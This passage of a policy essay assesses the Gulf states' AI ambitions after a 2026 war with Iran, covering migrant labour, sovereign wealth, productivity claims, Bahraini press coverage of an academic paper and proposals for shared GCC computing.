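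The AI sector depends more on which workers stay than on how many. A Syrian woman in Dubai who had taken a pay cut told AFP that she stayed because she "had no other option", but experienced AI engineers usually have other options. Dubai could therefore regain its whole population and still lose some of the people Alexander's enabler refers to. No source yet shows whether this has happened. BCG's latest data end in December 2025, and BCG says it is too early to tell how the war will affect them.

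Complaints in the press are also likely to understate the damage. Many of the 38 workers whom Human Rights Watch interviewed in March were afraid to speak to journalists or rights groups, even anonymously. *Gulf States*, a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, describes police checking migrants' phones for pictures of attacks. Amnesty documented more than 1,000 arrests across the six countries for sharing or expressing views about the war. A restaurant worker in Kuwait said that people had been fined up to 1,000 dinars, nearly seven times his monthly salary of 150. Skilled migrants who value free speech may also hesitate to move to a country where a photo can lead to arrest.

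A shortage of experts would hurt some of the Gulf's plans more than others. A finished data centre needs few staff, and its foreign customers can keep their engineers at home. Developing Arabic models or new AI products takes many more experts. The Gulf could therefore host other companies' AI on a large scale even if it attracted few experts. That might explain why Alexander doesn't include talent in his closing list of strengths.

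### Whether migrants would absorb the job losses

Economists disagree widely about how many jobs AI will replace. Alexander cites a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that half of junior office jobs could disappear within five years. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from August 2025 that only 2.5% of American jobs would be at risk if companies everywhere adopted the uses of AI that existed then. In a survey by the Tencent Research Institute, 40% of Chinese workers feared for their jobs. A government with mass unemployment among its own citizens has to support them and may face unrest.

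Alexander argues that Gulf governments are better placed for two reasons. Migrants hold most private-sector jobs, from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar, and could "be compelled to leave" if they lost them. Most of the governments are also rich enough to compensate citizens who lose their jobs. The table shows GLMM's latest figures, with the number of citizens calculated by subtraction.

| Country and year | Private-sector workers | Share who are migrants | Citizens in private-sector jobs |
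|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar, 2023 | 1.72 million | 99.4% | 11,000 |
| Kuwait, 2024 | 1.74 million | 95.8% | 74,000 |
| Bahrain, 2022 | 0.61 million | 81.4% | 113,000 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 11.84 million | 79.7% | 2.41 million |
| Oman, 2024 | 1.84 million | 78.0% | 405,000 |
| UAE | 5.48 million (2022) | Not published | Not published |

Definitions vary between countries, but the differences in the figures are too large for that to matter much. Suppose AI eliminated a tenth of private-sector jobs, with citizens and migrants losing the same share. Qatar would lose 172,000 jobs, only about 1,100 of them held by Qataris. In Saudi Arabia, 241,000 citizens would lose their jobs. About 80% of the citizens counted in the table are Saudis, so the argument is weakest in the country where most Gulf citizens live.

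However, AI is unlikely to affect migrants and citizens equally. The AI of 2026 is much better at office work than at laying bricks or cleaning hotel rooms, which many migrants do for a living. Citizens are more likely to work in offices, and many work for the state, which these figures leave out. Alexander concedes that clerical jobs in public administration, many of them held by citizens, are among the most exposed, and says governments will need to retrain people. This exposure seriously weakens his argument. In 2015 the IMF was already describing an economic model with few citizens in private-sector jobs and a high public wage bill. If most Qataris work for the government, it matters little to them that migrants hold 99% of the jobs outside it.

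Cheap migrant labour can also slow automation, because a company saves little by replacing a low-paid worker. Alexander hopes that AI will help Gulf economies move away from low-skilled foreign workers, but before the war Saudi Arabia was becoming more dependent on foreign workers overall. In 2024 its private sector added 1.44 million migrants and 108,000 citizens.

He also concedes that departing migrants would weaken demand in parts of the economy. The effect could be large, because migrants rent flats, eat in restaurants and send their children to private schools. He mentions that Kuwait would like to reduce migrants from 70% of its population to 30%, and that AI could help. Of every 100 residents of Kuwait, 30 are citizens. For those 30 to make up 70% of the population, the number of migrants would have to fall from 70 to about 13. Kuwait would lose 57% of its residents, along with most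 of the customers of its shops and landlords. No plausible amount of automation would do this quickly, but the example shows why governments cannot ignore the economic cost of migrants leaving.

Alexander acknowledges that losing a job and having to leave would be painful for migrants, but he does not discuss whether it would be fair. The Gulf states still class foreigners as temporary workers, as the Migration Policy Institute points out, whereas immigrants in Europe and North America can often become citizens and vote. Gulf citizens have few chances to vote either, but their rulers need their loyalty and so have reason to protect them. A migrant who had to leave would return to a family in Kerala or Manila that may depend on the money he sent. His unemployment would not appear in Gulf statistics, which could therefore understate the harm AI did to people working in the region.

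### Whether governments could compensate citizens

Alexander also concedes that wealth per citizen varies widely. He compares each country's sovereign wealth and oil and gas reserves with its number of citizens, and concludes that the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait could afford a generous basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain have less per citizen, which he says is why they prioritize diversification and retraining.

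If ADIA paid out 3% of its $1.2 trillion each year, the UAE's roughly one million citizens could receive about $36,000 each. Saudi Arabia's PIF has roughly $900 billion and the kingdom has about 20 million citizens, so the same rate would give each Saudi $1,350. This rough estimate ignores other funds and the oil still in the ground, and ADIA belongs to Abu Dhabi, so an Emirati from Ajman has no direct claim on it. Even so, the UAE could replace a salary for every citizen, while Saudi Arabia could do so only for the minority who lost their jobs.

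The war has weakened the case for two of the three rich countries, Kuwait and Qatar, which may need their reserves to cover budget deficits. Both countries still have far more per citizen than Saudi Arabia, but less to spare than Alexander assumed when he wrote most of the paper in February.

### Migrants as both an attraction and a cushion

Alexander wants migrants to settle in the Gulf, but he also counts on them leaving if AI takes their jobs. These ideas are compatible if they apply to different people. An AI engineer with a Golden Visa can stay without a job, but a call-centre worker on an ordinary work visa has to leave after losing theirs.

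But it is not always clear in advance who belongs in which group. The UAE is offering Golden Visas to 100,000 coders, and Alexander himself writes that AI agents have begun to match human coders. The government may be promising long-term residence to some of the first people AI replaces. A growing city also wants to attract accountants, designers and junior lawyers now, but AI may soon do much of their work.

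Long-term residence also makes the cushion smaller, because the state can't send home migrants who are entitled to stay after losing a job. The war may speed this up. Alexander cites a proposal by Sultan Al Qassemi, an Emirati writer, to expand the Golden Visa scheme to restore confidence. That would help keep skilled people, but governments would then have to decide what they owe unemployed foreigners who can remain.

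Splitting migrants into two groups therefore works best for those who are hardest or easiest to replace. Qatar can court a few hundred leading researchers while it replaces some of its foreign clerks with software. For the many professionals in between, Gulf states have to choose between offering security and keeping the freedom to send people away, and those who could work in other countries will probably notice which the states prefer.

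### How much AI has raised productivity

AI is also supposed to suit Gulf economies because it can make them more productive. Alexander's largest figures come from oil companies. Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, reported that AI created $500 million of value in 2023. Saudi Aramco reported $1.8 billion of "AI-driven Technology Realized Value" for 2024, and had put more than 200 of its 442 possible uses of AI into practice. In January 2026 its chief executive said he expected a larger gain for 2025. One of the most valuable uses is mapping underground reservoirs, which helps engineers choose where to drill and avoid some expensive wells.

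These savings are plausible, but they are the companies' own estimates. Alexander recommends some scepticism, though he thinks there is evidence behind the claims. To calculate the value of AI, a company has to estimate what it would have spent or produced without it, and a generous estimate makes the gain look larger. Adnoc and Aramco may also define value differently, so their figures can't reliably be compared or added. Even if the $1.8 billion figure is accurate, it is less than 2% of Aramco's 2024 profit of about $106 billion. Better drilling also makes oil more profitable, but it doesn't diversify the economy.

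For the rest of the economy, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in Dubai on 3 February 2026, less than four weeks before the war, that AI could raise the Gulf's non-oil GDP by up to 2.8%. If about 70% of Gulf GDP is non-oil, that would be worth about $47 billion a year. Even the full gain would take more than three years to make up for the roughly $160 billion the IMF has cut from its 2026 forecasts since April. The gain could continue long after the region recovers, but governments cannot count on it to fund this year's spending.

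The evidence from government is mostly plans. Dubai has identified 183 possible uses of AI and launched 75 pilot projects, and Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion over three years on a digital strategy that includes 200 AI tools. Faster customs checks or permits would benefit businesses, but much of the financial saving would have to come from employing fewer clerks, many of whom are citizens. Services may improve even if governments keep all their clerks, but the wage bill will not fall. Governments that lay clerks off will have to pay for some of the retraining and compensation that Alexander's argument relies on.

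## Bahrain and the regional press

Most of Alexander's evidence comes from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so it is unclear how much applies to the smaller states. Bahrain, the smallest of the six, hosted the region's first large cloud data centres and lost them in the war. In May 2026 the Gulf Daily News (GDN), an English-language Bahraini newspaper, nevertheless presented the paper as good news for Bahrain.

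### How the GDN reported the paper

The GDN opened by saying that Bahrain, "alongside other GCC countries", remained well positioned to play a major role in AI, and called this a key finding. The wording closely follows Alexander's abstract, where he applies it to the GCC as a whole and uses it to describe the draft he finished before the war. His conclusion after the war began is also about the region, and he never says this about Bahrain in particular. The GDN also put Bahrain first, although Alexander lists it last among the six states. A finding about all six countries together does not necessarily apply to each of them, since the Gulf could become a major hub without a new data centre in Bahrain.

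The rest of the article is mostly accurate. The quotations all come from the paper, including the closing list of strengths that "few countries can match". The GDN reported that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi lead the region and that the states are competing. It also included the warnings that data centres are vulnerable military targets and that protecting them will raise costs. But it left out nearly everything unfavourable that Alexander wrote about Bahrain.

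| What Alexander wrote | In the GDN's article |
|---|---|
| Bahrain's "Cloud First" policy helped attract AWS | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the most substantial AI efforts | Yes |
| Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman have only limited data centre capacity | No |
| Bahrain has more modest wealth per citizen than the UAE, Qatar or Kuwait | No |
| Bahrain will probably run a sizeable budget deficit in 2026 | No |
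| Drones twice disrupted AWS in Bahrain in March | No, only that data centres "across the region" were targets |
| Bahrain ranks 22nd of 69 economies for competitiveness | No |

The GDN's most important omission is the damage to AWS. The newspaper cited the company's arrival in 2019 as a sign of Bahrain's commitment to technology, but did not mention that AWS's data centres there were out of service. By then AWS had told customers that its Bahrain region would be unavailable for several months. The omission of the deficit also matters. The GDN repeated Alexander's point that the war might temporarily reduce the capital available, but not his forecast that Bahrain would be among the three states with the largest budget problems, or his warning that such states might cut their AI investment.

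The GDN also left out the flattering competitiveness ranking, so it did not cut only bad news. A short article has to omit most of a long paper. Editors may also have been cautious about describing war damage at home because people across the Gulf had been arrested for sharing images of attacks, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The newspaper added that Tamkeen, the state labour fund, plans to train 50,000 Bahrainis in AI skills by 2030. That would equal about 44% of the Bahraini citizens in private-sector jobs. Saudi Arabia's first programme trained a million people within a year, equal to about 41% of Saudi citizens in private-sector jobs. Bahrain's target is therefore respectable but does not put it ahead of Saudi Arabia.

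The GDN also wrote that Bahrain was among the first in the region to introduce AI legislation, citing a law the Shura Council approved in April 2024. The council is the appointed upper house of parliament, and a bill also needs approval from the elected lower house and the king to become law. The council's approval shows interest in regulating AI, but not that companies in Bahrain have rules they can rely on.

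### Other coverage in the region

The GDN's article appears to be the only press report on Alexander's paper in English or Arabic. Other Gulf outlets covered the question he asks, and most were optimistic.

In *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, published on 5 June in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Combs (2026) reported that experts at a forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The ceasefire was then nearly two months old, but six days later Iran was again attacking American military targets in Bahrain.

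In September the same newspaper published *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (Cabral, 2026), which reported permanent losses affecting four of AWS's nine zones in the Middle East. This is consistent with Combs's article, which was about plans for AI rather than existing cloud services. But a reader who saw only Combs's article would have learned little about what the war had done to companies already there.

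In July, the Bahraini Arabic daily Al-Bilad (2026) carried a similar message under the headline *"Foreign Policy": Iran's Attacks Will Not Disrupt Gulf Ambitions in Artificial Intelligence*. The article described a long report in the American magazine, evidently a commentary by Mohammed Soliman that the Middle East Institute lists among his outside publications. Al-Bilad's headline is more certain than Soliman's own title, which says only that the attacks "need not" change the Gulf's ambitions.

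The articles in both newspapers reported the views of individual authors, though a reader in Bahrain might take them for the verdicts of an American university and an American magazine. The two authors know the same literature. Alexander cites Soliman's earlier work, and both give similar lists of Gulf advantages. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

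In late July, two weeks after Trump declared the ceasefire over, the Saudi newspaper Arab News wrote that the GCC states were becoming partners in the physical infrastructure of AI. On 17 September, two days after AWS announced the permanent loss of customers' data, the newspaper published an opinion piece by El Masri (2026), *The GCC's governance advantage in the AI race*. Good governance could still be an advantage after such a loss, although it does not keep data centres running.

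The more sceptical analysis came mainly from outside the region. AGSI, in Washington, argued that the war had made computing a security issue. The Middle East Institute, also in Washington, publishes both Soliman's optimistic work and more doubtful views. A summary on its *Artificial Intelligence* page warns that severe water scarcity and physically vulnerable infrastructure raise "pressing questions" about whether the Gulf's AI plans can last and grow.

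Within the Gulf, doubts appeared more often in business reporting than in commentary. In October, MEED found that most of the region's planned data centres were still at the design stage, which damaged the optimistic case more than many opinion pieces would have. Many Gulf newspapers have owners close to their governments, so optimistic coverage is weak evidence that investors are confident.

### How the seven enablers apply to Bahrain

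Bahrain's early success supports Alexander's view that leadership and the business environment matter. In 2017 the government adopted its Cloud First policy, under which public bodies were to consider cloud services before buying their own servers. A government that plans to buy cloud services makes it less risky for a company to build in the country, because some demand will exist from the start. AWS opened its Bahrain region two years later. Bahrain had less money than most of its neighbours and a much smaller market than Saudi Arabia, so good policy probably made a difference.

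Bahrain's neighbours can copy a good policy and add money to it. AWS opened a region in the UAE three years after the one in Bahrain, and it has since promised new capacity in Saudi Arabia. Bahrain also has no state-backed AI company on the scale of G42 or HUMAIN.

Bahrain is still good at digital government. In November Akhbar Al-Khaleej (2026), another Bahraini daily, reported under the Arabic headline *Bahrain Rises to 14th in the World in the UN E-Government Index* that the country also ranked ninth for digital services and fourth for infrastructure. Bahrain had just lost its main cloud region, but the UN's infrastructure measure is mostly based on how many people have internet access and mobile subscriptions. It reflects how easily Bahrainis can use online services and doesn't cover where the computers behind those services are or how well they would survive an attack.

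Capital is a much greater weakness. Bahrain's GDP was roughly $47 billion in 2024. At the Abu Dhabi campus's price, one gigawatt would cost $30 billion, or almost two thirds of that. Even 100 MW would cost $3 billion, or about 6% of GDP, in a country whose economy is shrinking sharply this year. Foreign companies could pay instead, but they would have to choose Bahrain over neighbours that can share the cost.

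Alexander's examples of cheap power also come from outside Bahrain. The Middle East Institute notes that Bahrain has signed a memorandum with the United States on peaceful nuclear energy, but that is only an early step toward a working reactor. Bahrain also has not had the respite from Iranian attacks that the UAE seems to have gained through diplomacy.

Bahrain's size makes this harder to solve. Its main island is only about 50 km long and 16 km wide. The UAE can at least consider spreading its AI campus across several emirates, and Saudi Arabia can build on the Red Sea coast, more than 1,000 km from the Gulf. A company that spread its sites across Bahrain would still have all of them within easy range of Iranian drones. Bahrain's only coast is inside the Gulf, so its undersea cables are exposed too.

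There is little evidence about AI talent in Bahrain. Alexander gives expatriates' rankings for four Gulf states but not Bahrain, and his figures on AI migration cover only the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The United States is Bahrain's closest international partner, and the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters there. This gives Washington a strong reason to defend Bahrain and Iran a reason to attack it. But the alliance has not given Bahrain the access to chips that the UAE now has, and Alexander describes no Bahraini chip agreement.

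Bahrain's strongest advantage in AI was therefore its business environment, and the best evidence of this was that AWS operated there. The war damaged both the country's reputation for stability and the main project that reputation had attracted.

### What Amazon and Bahrain have said since September

AWS has said little about Bahrain since its September notice and has not promised to rebuild. It told customers that it had "exhausted every option" to recover data they had not already moved, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

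Money should not be the main obstacle to a new Amazon region in Bahrain. Haranas reported that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so a hypothetical $2 billion for the region would be less than 1% of one year's spending. Amazon has to decide whether it wants more data centres on an island that Iran is still threatening, when it could serve some of the same customers from Saudi Arabia.

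Bahrain's government does not appear to have commented publicly on the permanent loss, but it has kept buying Amazon's services. On 19 October its Information and eGovernment Authority announced that it had renewed an agreement with Computer World, the company AWS has approved to serve Bahrain's public sector, according to TradeArabia's *Bahrain's iGA signs strategic deal with Computer World* (2026). Telecompaper's *Bahrain's iGA renews partnership with Computer World to strengthen cloud services* also reported the renewal.

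With the Bahrain region offline, any AWS services the government uses must run in another country for now. The renewal therefore suggests that Bahrain is keeping its Cloud First policy, but as a customer rather than a host. That may be sensible, since ministries need working systems more than nearby servers. But the renewal doesn't indicate that AWS is coming back, and it doesn't help Bahrain become part of an AI hub.

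### Soliman's proposal for shared computing

Before the war, Soliman proposed a plan that could have given Bahrain a larger role. In *From Crude to Compute*, a December 2025 report for the Middle East Institute, he called for a "GCC AI stack", a shared system covering everything from chips and power to data centres and software. He thought the six states together could account for 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade.

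Soliman proposed that the UAE and Saudi Arabia build quickly without waiting for all the states to agree, and that the others connect to their systems later. A regional network would then pool computing from public and private data centres, much as China has been trying to do since 2024. He counted 36 data centres in Saudi Arabia, 34 in the UAE, 11 in Qatar, five in Bahrain and four in Kuwait. These counts don't reflect the size of each centre and date from before the attacks, but they show why a small state would want to share computing.

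He gave the example of a model that works in Arabic and English. Engineers would train it on chips in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, each country would keep its data at home under its own laws, and government agencies in all six countries could use it. A Bahraini ministry could then have a model that covered local laws and documents without Bahrain building a training centre.

Soliman also proposed a joint investment fund, common rules for moving data across borders, and a larger role for the electricity network that already links the six states. The network exists mainly for emergencies and can carry up to 1.2 GW. That is a useful amount for Bahrain, but less than a quarter of what the Abu Dhabi campus alone is meant to use, so sharing power on the scale of the Gulf's AI plans would require much larger connections.

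A joint fund would not by itself make Bahrain richer. If each state contributed 1% of its GDP, the fund would collect about $24 billion, enough for 800 MW at Abu Dhabi's price, and Bahrain's share would be about $470 million. If the fund divided the computing in proportion to contributions, Bahrain would get about 16 MW, the same as it could buy alone at that price. It would gain only if a larger project cost less per megawatt, if the fund could get chips that Bahrain could not, or if richer members subsidised it. The first two are plausible, and there is precedent for the third, since Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE promised Bahrain $10 billion of support in 2018, when its finances were in trouble.

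Since the war, the best argument for sharing has been the need for backups. Some AWS customers in Bahrain lost data because they had no copy elsewhere. Common data rules would allow a Bahraini bank or hospital to keep a copy on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, where an attack on Bahrain would not affect it. This would cost far less than building a joint AI campus. The Red Sea coast would also be safer than Kuwait or Dubai, but the Houthis can still threaten it, so the most important data would need a copy outside the region too.

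### Why the Gulf states are not pooling their plans

Alexander thought there was "logic" in Soliman's idea. He mentioned earlier Gulf cooperation in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals, and some discussion in the GCC's e-government committee, but he saw "no sign" of a joint AI initiative and did not explain why.

One likely reason is that the states that could best afford a shared system would gain the least from it. Abu Dhabi already has its own money, chips and campus, and Bahrain would bring it few additional customers. Abu Dhabi would also lose some control. Its rivalry with Saudi Arabia, which *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes, makes sharing even harder.

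American policy adds another obstacle. Soliman pointed out that Washington assesses each Gulf country separately, and he wanted it to treat all six as trusted AI allies. But in July it gave the UAE easier access to chips than the other five, in return for security commitments that the UAE will not want to endanger. If the UAE's data centres belonged to a common network, American officials might ask about every partner's ties to China, including Saudi Arabia's.

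The history of Gulf cooperation is also less encouraging than Alexander's examples suggest. Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman once jointly owned Gulf Air. Qatar and Abu Dhabi built their own airlines and left, Oman followed, and by 2007 Bahrain was the only owner. AI could follow the same pattern because the richest states already have national companies they want to promote. But joint ventures can last when each partner has a clear reason to stay. Bahrain still shares a petrochemical company, founded in 1979, with state-owned partners from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

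Soliman answered the objection about rivalry by arguing that competition pushes every Gulf state to build faster, which would leave more capacity to connect later. He also thought that growing interest in joint air defence, after attacks on Doha in 2025, made shared computing less far-fetched. The war has strengthened the case for common defence, but military cooperation does not have to lead to cooperation on AI. A state can share radar warnings with its neighbours without letting them run software on its best chips.

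In April members of Bahrain's parliament asked their government to work with the other GCC states on a unified AI strategy. The GDN said it would cover education, governance, ethics, innovation and partnerships with companies, and let the states pool their surplus capital. Alexander had named surplus capital as an advantage without suggesting that the states would combine it. The topics the GDN listed include neither a joint fund nor shared data centres. A common school curriculum or code of ethics would be much easier to agree on than either of those, but would do little to replace the computing Bahrain has lost.

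Bahrain could get some of the benefits without a GCC plan. Its ministries and companies could rent computing from G42 or HUMAIN, and November's US rules on Chinese customers would not prevent this. Bahrain would mainly need to ensure that its laws let sensitive data leave the country. It could then use AI widely even if AWS never returned, but most of the construction and the revenue from hosting would go to its neighbours.
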